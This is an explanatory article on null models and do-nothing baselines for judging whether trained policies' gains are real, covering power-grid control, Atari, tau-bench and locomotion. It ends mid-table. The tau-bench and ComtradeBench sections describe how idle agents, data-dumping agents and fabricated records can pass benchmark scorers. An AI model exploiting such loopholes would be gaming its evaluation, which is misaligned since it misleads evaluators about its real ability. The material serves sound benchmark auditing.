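# Null models for judging whether an optimized policy's gains are meaningful

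## What is a null model of a policy, and how does it differ from a strong baseline?

A null model of a policy is a reference that goes through the same evaluation as the policy but lacks the one ingredient that people credit for the policy's score. If a trained controller keeps a simulated power grid running for three days, a suitable null model might be a controller that never touches a switch. If the grid also runs for three days with that controller, the training has added nothing that the evaluation can detect. Researchers need null models because a score alone combines the policy's contribution with the effects of the environment, the scoring rule and luck.

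A policy is a rule that maps what a system has observed to what it does next. Policies range from the simple rule a thermostat follows to the complicated one followed by a language model that operates a web browser. An evaluator runs the policy on a set of tasks and returns a score that stands in for how well the policy did. An optimizer changes the policy, or picks among many candidates, to raise the score. Optimization pressure is the amount of selection or training applied. A developer who keeps the best of ten thousand variants applies more of it than one who keeps the best of ten.

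An optimizer accepts any change that raises the score, whether the change makes the policy better at the task, exploits a quirk in the scoring rule, or happens to suit the particular test cases. A gain is spurious if it does not come from the ability or mechanism credited with it. A null model is a way to find out how large a spurious gain could be.

### Null models in statistics and network science

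In statistics, a null hypothesis describes what the data would look like if the effect under study did not exist. A null model is a version of that description that a researcher can build and measure. For example, suppose a social network seems to contain tight groups of friends. Some of that clustering would appear even if people made friends at random, because a person with many links will have links into every group. The researcher therefore builds a random network that keeps each person's number of links (their degree) and leaves everything else to chance. One way is to cut every link in half, which leaves each person with as many loose ends as they had links, and then join the loose ends at random.

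In a network with m links, two people with degrees k₁ and k₂ can expect about k₁k₂/2m links between them. With 100 links in all, a person of degree 10 and a person of degree 20 should share about 10 × 20 / 200 = 1 link by chance, so an actual link between them needs no special explanation. Two people of degree 2 should share 0.02 links, and a link between them is much better evidence of some real affinity. Modularity, a standard measure of how well a network divides into groups, adds up this comparison over every pair of people i and j:

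Q = (1/2m) Σ [A(i,j) − k(i)k(j)/2m] δ(i,j)

Here A(i,j) is 1 if the two people have a link and 0 otherwise, and δ(i,j) is 1 if they belong to the same group and 0 otherwise. If Q is close to zero, the degrees alone account for the links inside the groups. If Q is well above zero, something besides the degrees also affects those links, but the calculation does not identify what.

The features a null model keeps determine which patterns seem significant. Compared with a random network that had the same total number of links but not the original degrees, the popular person's many links would seem significant. The null model above keeps the degrees, so links that popularity alone would explain don't count as evidence of friendship between groups.

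### The same idea applied to policies

A null model of a policy keeps the conditions of the evaluation (the tasks, the scoring rule, the number of attempts and any tools the policy may use) but removes the ingredient being credited with the gain. If J(π) is the average score of a policy π and J(π₀) is the average score of its null model, the gain attributable to the ingredient is J(π) − J(π₀), which may be much smaller than J(π). Repeated runs of the null model also give a spread of scores, called the null distribution, and a gain means little unless it is clearly larger than that spread.

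Different claims call for different null models. Five of them cover most of the cases that arise with optimized policies.

| Null model | What it does | Ingredient it removes | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null policy | Does nothing, or acts at random | Any purposeful choice of action | The policy's actions raise the score |
| Fixed sequence | Repeats the same list of actions whatever happens | Response to observations | The policy reacts to what it observes |
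| Random search | Draws candidates blindly and keeps the best | Guidance from the search method | The search method finds better candidates than chance does |
| Random reward | Trains on a signal drawn independently of output quality | Information in the training signal | The policy improved because the reward marked good outputs |
| Constant answer | Gives one prepared answer to every question | Any relation between answer and question | The evaluator's score reflects the quality of the answer |

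The fixed sequence is a null policy too, since it can replace the policy during the evaluation. Random search and random reward replace part of the process that produced the policy, and comparisons with them are fair only on a matched budget, meaning the same limit on trials, tokens, money or compute. The constant answer mainly tests the evaluator.

A developer can easily choose the wrong null model. An agent that beats a do-nothing policy by a wide margin may still ignore everything it observes, which only a comparison with a fixed sequence of actions would reveal. Researchers can also disagree about which features a fair null model should keep. Even the do-nothing policy, the crudest null model, is worth running because some evaluations, such as the customer-service agent test tau-bench, give credit for inaction.

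### Strong baselines and the question of adoption

A strong baseline is the best available alternative method, properly tuned. Comparing a new policy with it helps someone decide whether to use the policy. The same distinction exists in medicine, where a trial against a placebo tests whether a drug's active substance has any effect, and a trial against the current standard drug tests whether doctors should switch. A drug can easily beat a placebo but fail to beat the standard drug.

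In engineering, the strong baseline is often an ordinary policy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the random policy as a sanity check that should usually perform poorly. For communication networks, it names the rule-based policy already in production as the most important practical baseline. It adds that a new method's result is not convincing if the method beats only a random policy and a weak neural network.

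The case for adopting a policy π rests on J(π) − J(π₁), where J(π₁) is the strong baseline's score, while the case for the credited ingredient rests on J(π) − J(π₀), where J(π₀) is the null model's score. The first difference can be negative while the second is large if the ingredient works but an older method scores higher.

A policy can also beat a strong baseline without beating a null model. This shouldn't happen when the null model is a do-nothing policy, because doing nothing is always an option and a properly chosen strong baseline should score at least as well. But most null models remove only part of a policy. Suppose a new controller combines a neural network with a simulator that checks each action before the controller takes it. The controller might beat every rival because of the simulator, and score just as well with its neural network replaced by a random ordering of the actions.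 It would then be the right controller to adopt, but the claim that the neural network had learned something useful would be false.

### A worked case: running a power network

Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) is a series of competitions that the French grid operator RTE started in 2019. A program, called the agent, operates a simulated electricity grid in five-minute steps. The main danger is overload. When a line carries more than its limit for too long, it disconnects and its power moves to the remaining lines, which can then fail in turn until the grid blacks out and the episode ends. Agents can respond by changing the grid's topology, for instance by moving a line from one busbar (a conductor to which lines, generators and consumers attach) to another inside a substation. Such changes cost very little compared with paying power stations to alter their output, but there are tens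 of thousands of possible changes.

The organisers used null policies from the first competition. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2019) describes three reference agents. The first does nothing and leaves the grid in its normal arrangement, with every line in service. The second also does nothing, but starts from a different fixed arrangement. The third, the greedy agent, simulates each available action for the next step and takes the one with the largest immediate benefit. Doing nothing was much better than acting at random, because the normal arrangement is already robust most of the time.

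Later competitions used the do-nothing agent as a reference point on the scoring scale. The 2022 score combines three costs: electricity lost as heat in the lines, the agent's interventions, and the value of the electricity customers don't receive after a blackout (Serré, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2022, *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality*). The blackout cost is by far the largest. The organisers average these costs over the test scenarios and rescale the result to run from −100 to 100, with 0 for an agent that does nothing at every step. An agent that completes every episode earns 80, and reaches 100 only if it also minimises the cost of losses and operations (Lehna, Holzhüter and colleagues, 2024, *HUGO*).

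Any positive score on this scale is therefore a gain over the null model. Readers need the survival times to see how long the grid lasts when nobody intervenes, because the score doesn't show it.

Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control*, compared a range of agents on the 2022 grid, which has 118 substations and 186 lines. The researchers reduced the set of possible topology changes to 2,030. They tested every agent on 52 week-long scenarios of 2,016 steps each, using 20 random seeds, which fix chance events such as the line outages that an artificial opponent causes.

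- The greedy agent involves no learning. When any line passes 90% of its capacity, it simulates all 2,030 actions one step ahead and takes the one that leaves the most heavily loaded line with the lowest load.

- "Senior" is the reinforcement-learning agent, and Lehna and colleagues built it in stages. A greedy rule called the Tutor first played through many scenarios. A neural network, the Junior, learned to copy the Tutor's choices. The Senior network started from the Junior's weights and continued with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that adjusts a network by trial and error towards higher reward. The finished agent intervenes only when a line passes 95% of capacity. It then sorts the actions by the network's preference and simulates them in that order until one brings the load back under 95%.

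- The soft-label agent learns by imitation alone. Its training data come from the greedy agent, but the network learns a weight for every action and not just the winner. The weight of an action is proportional to exp((1 − ρ)/0.01), where ρ is the highest line load that the simulator predicts after it. An action that leaves a peak of 80% thus gets about 2.7 times the weight of one that leaves 81%, and about 150 times the weight of one that leaves 85%. Near-ties stay near-ties, which a label for the single best action would conceal.

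All three also reconnect lines automatically and return the grid to its normal arrangement when loads are low.

| Agent | Mean score (standard deviation) | Median survival in steps | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 (0) | 229 | 19 hours |
| Greedy rule | 37.91 (3.89) | 1,014 | 3.5 days |
| Senior, as published | 37.13 (4.49) | 988 | 3.4 days |
| Senior, with software fix | 39.40 (2.98) | 1,026 | 3.6 days |
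| Soft-label imitation, plain network | 40.73 (4.16) | 1,113 | 3.9 days |
| Soft-label imitation, graph network with outage check | 44.43 (3.27) | 1,299 | 4.5 days |

The fourth row is there because Hassouna and colleagues found that the simulation software was rejecting many valid actions at substations next to a disconnected line. They corrected this for the greedy and imitation agents and then re-ran Senior with the same correction, so the fair comparison is between Senior's 39.40 and the greedy agent's 37.91.

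Senior clearly beats the do-nothing null model. Its mean of 37 points is dozens of times larger than its standard error over 20 seeds, which is about 1, and the grid stays up more than four times as long as it does unattended. Senior differs little from the greedy rule, scoring 0.8 points lower as published and 1.5 points higher with the fix. If the seeds are treated as independent, the standard error of that second difference is about 1.1, so luck with the seeds could easily account for it. A reader who saw only the do-nothing row would conclude that reinforcement learning had solved a good part of the problem, but the greedy row shows that a short rule and a simulator do about as well.

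The imitation agents do better. The plain network leads the greedy rule by 2.8 points, a little over two standard errors. The strongest agent, which represents the grid as a graph and also checks what would happen if another line failed, leads by 6.5 points, a difference that Hassouna and colleagues found statistically significant. A learned policy can therefore beat the greedy rule on this grid, even if it learned from that rule.

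### What the do-nothing agent cannot separate

Senior has at least four parts that the do-nothing agent lacks: the trained network, the simulator check, the automatic reconnection of lines and the return to the normal arrangement. The do-nothing agent's score of 0 therefore supports the claim that the four together keep the grid running, but not a claim about the network in particular. A null model for the network would keep the other three parts and put the actions in random order before the simulator check. No agent in the comparison has that design. The greedy agent comes closest because it keeps the simulator and the reconnection and return rules but uses no network. However, it also examines every action, whereas Senior stops at the first acceptable one.

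An earlier experiment shows how much of a learned agent's gain can come from additions that also help a simple rule. *Managing power grids through topology actions* (Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues, 2023) tested agents on a smaller grid from the 2020 competition, using 24 scenarios and 30 seeds. The original greedy Tutor scored 38.44. Its score rose to 48.90 after the researchers gave it 300 more actions, chosen because they keep the grid stable even when one line fails, and had it return to the normal arrangement in calm periods. Senior, the learned agent, scored 49.12 with the same actions and the same rule for returning to the normal arrangement (p = 0.85 for the difference).

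Senior is nearly 11 points better than the original Tutor, but almost the whole gap closes when Tutor's rule receives the same improvements, so reinforcement learning does not explain all of it. This is why the definition of a strong baseline includes the words "properly tuned". Lehna and colleagues could not reproduce the clear superiority of reinforcement learning that they say researchers often assume, though they did find that Senior chose its actions faster than the improved Tutor.

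A policy that does not get the best score can still be worth adopting because it is fast. In *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025) ran the same three-way comparison on a grid of only 14 substations. Without an opponent attacking the lines, the do-nothing agent survived 20.9% of the time steps, an agent trained with PPO survived 87.3% and the greedy agent survived all of them. But the greedy agent needed about 370 milliseconds for each decision, while the PPO agent needed about 2. On a large grid with tens of thousands of possible actions, checking every action at each step may be impractical. Van der Sar and colleagues take the PPO agent's lead over the do-nothing agent as confirmation that it learned meaningful behaviour. They are probably right, but the PPO agent also reconnects lines by a fixed rule, which may account for part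 of the 66-percentage-point gap.

The *HUGO* study gives an example of the more selective kind of null model. Lehna and colleagues extended Senior with a list of 500 "target topologies", whole-grid arrangements that had proved stable in earlier runs. The extended agent scored 41.26, against 37.13 for Senior, which was already a strong benchmark. But the extended agent also intervened earlier, at 85% line load instead of 95%, and that change alone might have produced the gain. To test this, the researchers retrained Senior to act from 85%, without the target topologies. This version scored 33.07, worse than the original. If it had scored 41, the extended agent would still have been a better choice than the original Senior, but the target topologies would not have explained its gain.

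Some trained policies perform worse than doing nothing. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) tested several learning methods on a 14-substation grid with episodes of 8,064 steps. Their best agent, which plans ahead with a tree search, survived 7,937 steps on average, while the do-nothing agent survived 847. An agent trained with a deep Q-network, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action, survived 89. A new policy that survived 500 steps would last more than five times as long as the deep Q-network agent but still do worse than the do-nothing agent.

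## What does a policy score by doing nothing or acting at random?

Many scoring rules give points to a policy that does nothing useful, so a score of zero seldom means zero ability. A person who guesses at random on a test with four options per question gets about a quarter of the answers right. On the 14-substation power grid, a policy that does nothing survives for about a tenth of the maximum time. The deep Q-network agent did worse than that but still had a positive raw score.

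Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) note in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that reinforcement learning researchers often set the zero of a raw scale at the worst return the interface permits, even if no policy could do so badly. An evaluator can make the scale more informative by setting zero at the score of a null policy, as the L2RPN organisers did with their do-nothing agent.

### The normalized score

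The usual way to move the zero is to calculate a normalized score:

N(π) = [J(π) − J(π₀)] / [J(π_ref) − J(π₀)]

Here J(π₀) is the null policy's score and J(π_ref) is the score of some reference, such as a human player or a perfect run. A policy gets 0 if it matches the null policy and 1 if it matches the reference, and scores can fall below 0 or above 1. If the score is the number of steps survived and the reference is a complete episode, the deep Q-network agent gets (89 − 847) / (8,064 − 847), or about −0.11. The negative value shows that the agent did worse than the null policy, which can't be seen from its raw score alone.

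The best-known use of this score is in Atari video games. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) sets 0 at the score of an agent that picks actions uniformly at random and 1 at the score of a human. Raw points are hard to compare between games because each game awards them on its own scale. Normalizing removes this difference, since multiplying all of a game's scores by ten would cancel in the division and adding 1,000 points to each would cancel in the subtractions. Researchers can therefore average results across games.

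The average can mislead when the human does hardly better than random play, because the denominator is then small. The numbers below are invented.

| Game | Random play | Human | Policy | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1,100 | 600 | 0.5 |
| B | 100 | 110 | 150 | 5 |

The policy beats random play by 500 points in game A and by 50 in game B, yet its normalized score is ten times higher in game B. If it scores 0.5 in nine games like A and 5 in one game like B, its mean is 0.95. That looks close to human level, although in nine of the ten games the policy gets only halfway from random play to human level. The median, 0.5, describes the policy much better.

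A small denominator also magnifies errors in measuring the null policy. Suppose the evaluator runs random play only a few times and gets an average of 105 instead of the true 100. The policy's score in game A barely changes, from 0.5 to 0.497, but its score in game B rises from 5 to 9. If the measured average is 112, the denominator in game B becomes negative and the policy gets −19, even though it beat both random play and the human. Evaluators should therefore publish the raw scores of the null policy and the reference beside the normalized score, so that readers can see when the two nearly coincide and the game is a poor measure of skill on any scale.

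### Three possible zero points

The formula doesn't determine which null policy to use. Consider an airline that might introduce an automated customer-service agent. It could put the zero at any of three points:

- No agent. The airline never installs the system, and its staff go on answering customers.
- An agent that takes no action. The airline installs the system and customers write to it, but it never replies or changes a booking.
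- An agent that acts uniformly at random. It looks up, changes and cancels bookings without regard to what customers want.

Comparing the agent with the first baseline shows whether the airline should install the system. Comparing it with the second shows whether the agent's actions help, and comparing it with the third shows whether its choice of actions matters.

People easily confuse the first two. The do-nothing agent in L2RPN leaves the grid unattended, but a real grid without the agent would still have human operators. Similarly, a no-treatment policy in medicine may differ from ordinary care. The two zero points are the same only if people keep doing the work while the agent is idle. In 2021, Vanessa Kosoy addressed this directly by proposing as a reference an agent that may hand each decision to a human and always does.

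### Baseline value and orthogonal value

Marklund and colleagues define their zero point as what would have happened without any agent. They need this baseline to distinguish a catastrophe from a result that merely falls short of the best possible.

In their model, an environment moves through a sequence of states, called a trajectory. Each state s has a reward r(s) that represents the designer's preferences. The value of a trajectory is the sum of γᵗ r(sₜ₊₁) over all steps t, where the factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The baseline value, V∅, is the expected value if the environment continues from its present state without the agent. The model has a separate rule for how the environment changes without the agent, so V∅ may differ from the expected value when the agent is present but idle.

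Performance below V∅ is harmful, but a robot that knocks over a vase also falls below V∅. Marklund and colleagues therefore add a second reference point, the orthogonal value V⊥, to measure how serious the harm is. It is the expected value of a trajectory that is statistically independent of the designer's preferences. Many trajectories would qualify, so they choose the one whose probability distribution has the shortest description as a computer program. Performance V is then η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

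V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅

When V∅ is greater than V⊥, this is the same as (V∅ − V) / (V∅ − V⊥) ≥ η. The left side is a normalized score that is 0 at the baseline value and 1 at the orthogonal value, except that higher numbers are worse. It also becomes unstable when the two reference values are close.

Marklund and colleagues calculate the baseline and orthogonal values for a toy world, a 48-by-48 grid whose edges wrap around. People want the state of the world to be near one randomly placed square and far from another. The state starts fairly near the good square because of past human effort. Without an agent, people keep improving it, moving it one square closer to the good square with probability 0.8 at each step. With γ = 0.9, the baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good starting position and 3.7 from later improvement. The orthogonal value is exactly 0, because a trajectory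 unrelated to the two squares is as likely to pass near the bad one as the good one.

These figures also show how much "no agent" and "no action" can differ. Once the agent is in place, only its actions change the state. An agent that always stays put keeps the starting position but stops the human improvement, so its value is about 4.1. That is (7.8 − 4.1) / 7.8, or 47% of the way from the baseline value to the orthogonal value. An evaluator who used inaction as the zero point would count an agent worth 5 as an improvement, although people would have reached 7.8 without it.

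Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that a bad position on a small grid is not a catastrophe, so they turn to the building game Minecraft. A human player has spent a long time building a city, and the designer is considering whether to add an AI helper. One very simple distribution, which fits in a program of 12 symbols, fills every cell of the world with a random type of block. Such a world almost certainly contains no city, so the drop from the baseline value to the orthogonal value means losing everything the player has built. It is also very unlikely to contain the structures the designer most detests, so the orthogonal value is far better than the worst case. This part of the argument is informal, and which distribution counts as simplest depends on the programming language. Marklund and colleagues expect the conclusion to be the same for all common languages but don't prove it.

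They considered random action as a reference but rejected it because its value depends too much on the environment. An agent that presses random buttons in Minecraft would hardly change the world, so its score would be slightly below the baseline value and far above the orthogonal value. In an environment where random actions have drastic effects, the same agent might do about as badly as the orthogonal trajectory. Matching the random agent's score could therefore mean doing almost no harm or severe harm, depending on the environment.

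This is a good reason not to treat random action as a fixed level of harm. Random action can still serve as a null model, since someone who claims that a policy chooses its actions well needs a comparison in which the choice is random. But the objection affects averages over Atari games, where a normalized score of 0 may mean quite different levels of play from one game to another.

### The uninformed policy

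*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), an earlier paper by the same researchers, describes a policy without ability more generally. It calls a policy uninformed if the policy contains no information about the environment or about what the designer wants. This means that I(π; ρ, r) = 0, where π is the policy, ρ is the true environment, r is the true reward function and I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The paper's standard example is an untrained neural network with random weights. A humanoid robot controlled by such a network would probably fall over and lie there.

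Doing nothing, acting at random and repeating a fixed sequence are all uninformed policies, provided that nobody used knowledge of the environment to choose them. They need not be equally good. Marklund and colleagues therefore define the "contemporary value" as the best expected performance that any uninformed policy can achieve:

V₀ = sup over π of E[ Σ ρ(o | π) r(o) ]

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o, and the expectation E averages over everything the agent might not know about the environment and the reward. V₀ is the score of the best policy anyone could pick in advance. In the paper's intended cases, all uninformed policies do about equally well, so the choice hardly matters. On a power grid, however, doing nothing is much better than acting at random, so an evaluator who wants a demanding null model should use the do-nothing agent. The evaluator should choose before seeing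 the test scores, because a null policy picked for its test scores contains information about the environment.

Marklund and colleagues apply the idea to a coding agent that maintains an electricity company's software. If the agent does nothing, the company keeps the value of its current human-run operation. If the agent acts at random, it will probably cause minor disruptions at most, because writing a change that the company's staff would accept takes some competence. All three zero points nearly coincide here because people still run the grid and can reject the agent's work, neither of which would be true if the agent controlled the switches directly.

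### The do-nothing agent on tau-bench

Tau-bench tests customer-service agents in conversation with a simulated customer. The agent has a written company policy and tools for reading and changing a database of orders or bookings. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent that ends every conversation immediately. It passed 6.0% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks. On the airline tasks, it outscored an agent built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which passed 35%.

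The do-nothing agent passes because the scorer compares the final state of the database with the correct final state after each conversation. For some tasks, it also checks that the agent's replies contain required text. Some customers ask for things that company policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the ticket, finds the rule and refuses, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that never replies also leaves it unchanged, so both agents pass if the task requires no text.

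The text check is also weak because it passes any output that contains the required text, which in some tasks is as short as "4". Zhu and colleagues ran a second agent that outputs all the data it can reach, and it passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the check by feeding an empty record of actions to tau-bench's published scoring code. The empty record passed 5 of the 115 retail tasks, or 4.3%. Zhu and colleagues' 6.0% would be about 7 of 115. The teams may have used different versions of the tasks or applied the text requirement differently, but both results put the retail floor at around 5%, far below the airline floor. Zhang and colleagues also found that the scorer works properly when a task requires a change. It passed a correct record of actions and failed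 the same record after they corrupted one database entry. The loophole is therefore confined to tasks whose correct outcome is no change.

*A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cuadron and colleagues found dozens of invalid tasks, which a revised set called tau-bench Verified corrects. Keren and colleagues compared the two versions and found that the revision had changed an expected action or substantially rewritten the customer's instructions in 8 of 50 airline tasks and 9 of 86 retail tasks. The repairs correct the expected outcomes, but an idle agent can still reach an outcome that requires no change. Tau-bench can also check which actions the agent took and what it told the customer, but in most tasks those checks don't count towards the main score. The final state of the database still decides the result, so an idle agent probably keeps some of the score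 it got on the original tasks.

The floor matters even more for tau-bench's measure of reliability, pass^k, which counts a task only if the agent passes it in all of k attempts. A real agent sometimes makes mistakes, so its score falls as k rises, while the do-nothing agent scores 38% on the original airline tasks for every k. Keren and colleagues measured pass^3 on the corrected airline tasks for ten pairings of an agent model with a simulated-customer model, and got scores from 22% to 68%. If the floor on the corrected tasks is still near 38%, six of the ten pairings score below the do-nothing agent.

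The score for doing nothing varies widely between benchmarks. On BIRD, which tests whether a model can turn questions into database queries, Zhu and colleagues' do-nothing agent scored 0%, so a zero there does mean that the agent achieved nothing. Zhang and colleagues audited their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, in which agents must collect trade records from an unreliable data service and remove the duplicates. An empty submission with a tidy description and activity log scored 0.648 out of 1, including full marks for completeness and for coping with faults. Treating 0.648 as the new zero would not fix the scale, because invented records scored 0.987, the same as the correct records.

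Zhu and colleagues' checklist for benchmark developers includes reporting the results of trivial agents, such as one that does nothing. Of the benchmarks they reviewed, OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer tasks, and KernelBench, which tests them on writing fast code for graphics processors, lacked these results.

### How a 38% floor changes the reading of a ten-point rise

Suppose a developer improves an agent and its score on the original tau-bench airline tasks rises from 40% to 50%, a relative gain of 25%. A do-nothing agent scores 38% on these tasks. If we rescale the scores so that the do-nothing agent gets 0 and a perfect agent gets 1, the old agent gets (40 − 38) / (100 − 38), or 0.03, and the new one gets (50 − 38) / (100 − 38), or 0.19. On this scale, the old agent barely beats the do-nothing agent and the new agent's margin is six times as large, though both are still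 far from competent.

This calculation assumes that each agent passes every task the idle agent passes, which may not be true. An active agent may give in to a customer, issue a forbidden refund, and fail a task it would have passed by doing nothing. The GPT-4o agent must have failed some of these tasks, because it scored below the idle agent's 38%.

The airline set has 50 tasks, so a floor of 38% means 19 of them need no action and the other 31 do. The active agents in this table are invented.

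| Agent | Passed of the 19 no-action tasks | Passed of the 31 other tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 19 | 0 | 38% |
| Old agent, version 1 | 19 | 1 | 40% |
| Old agent, version 2 | 9 | 11 | 40% |
| New agent, version 1 | 19 | 6 | 50% |
| New agent, version 2 | 14 | 11 | 50% |

Subtracting the floor describes version 1 correctly. The old agent passed 1 of the 31 tasks that need action (3%), and the new agent passed 6 (19%). In version 2, each agent passed 11 of the 31 (35%), and the new agent scored higher only because it made fewer forbidden changes. It may have learned to apply the company's rules, which would be a real improvement, or it may just have become more hesitant, though not enough to fail more of the tasks that need action.

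In general, let f be the share of tasks that the idle agent passes, a the share of those tasks that the active agent passes, and b the share of the remaining tasks that it passes. Its score is

J = f·a + (1 − f)·b

The normalized score (J − f) / (1 − f) equals b only when a = 1, and otherwise it is lower than b. An agent that scores 40% may have passed anywhere from 1 to 20 of the 31 tasks that need action, and an agent that scores 50% may have passed from 6 to 25. Because these ranges overlap, a rise from 40% to 50% doesn't by itself prove that the new agent is better at those tasks.

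An evaluator can avoid the approximation by running the do-nothing agent first, noting which tasks it passes, and reporting a and b separately. The figure for b then excludes the idle agent's contribution. The figure for a remains ambiguous because the scorer still can't distinguish a correct refusal from silence. To separate them, the evaluator has to check whether the agent looked up the booking and told the customer why it was refusing.

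## Does the policy respond to what it observes?

A controller is closed-loop if its observations affect its later actions, and open-loop if it follows a fixed sequence. A thermostat is closed-loop because it switches the heating according to the room's temperature. A timer that turns the heating on at six every morning is open-loop. If every winter day is much the same, the timer may keep the house just as comfortable, so you can't tell from the comfort alone which device is controlling the heating.

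A score also can't prove that a policy uses its observations if the environment always starts in the same state and has no randomness. A deterministic policy takes the same actions every time in such an environment, so replaying a recording of those actions would get exactly the same score.

A fixed sequence is itself a policy, so the best policy overall can never do worse than the best fixed sequence. The difference between them is the value of feedback:

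V = max over π of J(π) − max over a of J(a)

Here π is any policy, a is any fixed sequence of actions and J is the average score. V is positive if the right action depends on something the policy can observe that varies between runs. For example, suppose a prize is behind one of two doors and a light marks the correct one. If each door is equally likely, the best fixed choice wins half the time, a policy that uses the light always wins, and V is 0.5. If the prize is behind the left door 95% of the time, V is 0.05. A policy that wins 95% of the time might be using the light with occasional mistakes, or it might always open the left door.

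### Two tests for feedback

One test compares the policy with the best fixed sequence of actions. The evaluator finds the sequence that scores highest on the training cases, then runs it unchanged on the test cases. If the policy scores no higher, its use of observations has not improved the result. The best sequence is easy to find when there are few to try. An Atari game has up to 18 joystick actions and thousands of decisions, so the evaluator has to search for a good sequence or replay actions recorded from the policy itself. Replaying takes little computation, but if the replay scores poorly, another fixed sequence might still do well.

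The other test keeps the policy and changes its observations. The evaluator can mask an observation by replacing it with a blank or constant value, or shuffle observations so that the policy receives one from a different run. If no decision changes, the policy isn't using that observation in the cases tested. If decisions change, the observation affects the policy, but using it may not improve the score. A blank input may also disrupt a policy because it is unfamiliar. Shuffling reduces that problem because every shuffled value comes from an actual run.

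### Memorized play in Atari games

The Arcade Learning Environment, a testbed that runs Atari 2600 games, was originally deterministic. Each game started in the same state, and the same joystick moves always had the same result. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes a program called the Brute that exploits this. It stores every history it has tried, follows the best one so far, and occasionally takes a random action to look for a better one. In an earlier comparison, the Brute outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

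Machado and colleagues proposed "sticky actions" to defeat memorization. At each step, the environment ignores the new action with some probability, here 0.25, and repeats the previous one. A sequence that changes action 20 times then has only a 0.3% chance (0.75²⁰) of running exactly on schedule. A policy that uses the screen can correct for a late move. The researchers trained the Brute and a deep Q-network with and without sticky actions.

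| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | Deep Q-network, deterministic | Deep Q-network, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In the deterministic versions of Asterix and Space Invaders, the Brute scored about twice as much as the deep Q-network. Sticky actions reduced the Brute's score by at least 62% in every game, but never reduced the deep Q-network's by more than 11%.

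The 2015 Atari study by Mnih and colleagues had used a milder remedy, beginning each game with a random number of do-nothing actions. This blocks the simplest memorization, but the game remains deterministic after the start. Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still do well under this rule, and that it has no effect in Freeway.

The difference between the two remedies mattered in a 2018 dispute over Go-Explore, a method that returns to promising points in a game and explores from there. Irpan (2018), in *go explore*, pointed out that the reported results relied on resetting the game or replaying memorized actions to return to those points. The scores also came from games with only a random start, while the methods Go-Explore was compared with had faced sticky actions.

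### Oscillators that walk

Walking seems to need feedback, because a robot that ignores its own movements should soon fall over. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, tested this assumption on five simulated bodies. They gave each joint a target position that follows a wave:

q(t) = a sin(θ(t) + φ) + b

The amplitude a, phase shift φ and offset b are constants for each joint. The phase θ advances at one speed while a leg swings and at another while it supports the body. An optimizer tunes about a dozen such numbers, and the targets never depend on what the robot is doing. Raffin and colleagues compared the waves with PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), a stronger learning method, on a budget of one million steps.

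| Body | Fixed waves | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,235 | 796 | 4,514 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,400 | 1,770 | 10,538 |
| Hopper | 1,241 | 1,817 | 4,039 |
| Swimmer | 356 | 334 | 240 |
| Walker | 1,508 | 1,817 | 3,192 |

The waves beat PPO on three bodies and SAC on one. PPO's results for Hopper and Walker are identical down to the standard error, so one may be a copying error. A moderate score on these tasks is therefore weak evidence that a policy uses feedback to balance. SAC's large leads are better evidence but not proof, because simple waves are only a small family of fixed sequences and others might score higher. With three times the budget, the waves reached 4,003 on HalfCheetah.

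The waves also rely on some feedback. A low-level controller uses the measured position and speed of each joint to turn the targets into motor forces. Raffin and colleagues count this controller as part of the environment, so their comparison removes feedback only from the choice of targets.

Their experiments with faulty sensors also show why masking needs careful interpretation. SAC's score fell quickly when the researchers added noise to one sensor, but a version trained with that noise learned to ignore the sensor and performed much better. The original policy was therefore sensitive to an observation it didn't need.

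### The voltage-clamp audit

*When Does Feedback Help?* (Nyaupane and Bhupatiraju, 2026) applied both tests to policies that design voltage-clamp experiments on simulated cells. In these experiments, a scientist holds a cell's membrane at chosen voltages and measures the current that flows through its ion channels. The sequence of voltage pulses is called the protocol, and a good one produces currents that reveal how the channels behave.

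In the first task, a policy chooses two pulses, each either short (S, 2 milliseconds) or long (L, 12 milliseconds). The policy is a small recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next, and it receives the current from the first pulse before choosing the second. The reward is the improvement in predicting the cell's response to another pulse, measured in nats, a unit of information. On the training cell, the four protocols scored 0.75 (SS), 1.14 (SL), 1.02 (LS) and 1.30 (LL).

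The researchers trained five policies and ran each on 240 combinations of channel speed, apparatus distortion, noise and random seed. The channel speeds were "off-grid", meaning that they weren't used in training. The policies chose LL in all 1,200 runs. Masking the current did not change any decisions.

| Controller | Gain on new test pulses (nats per sample) | Mean recording time (ms) |
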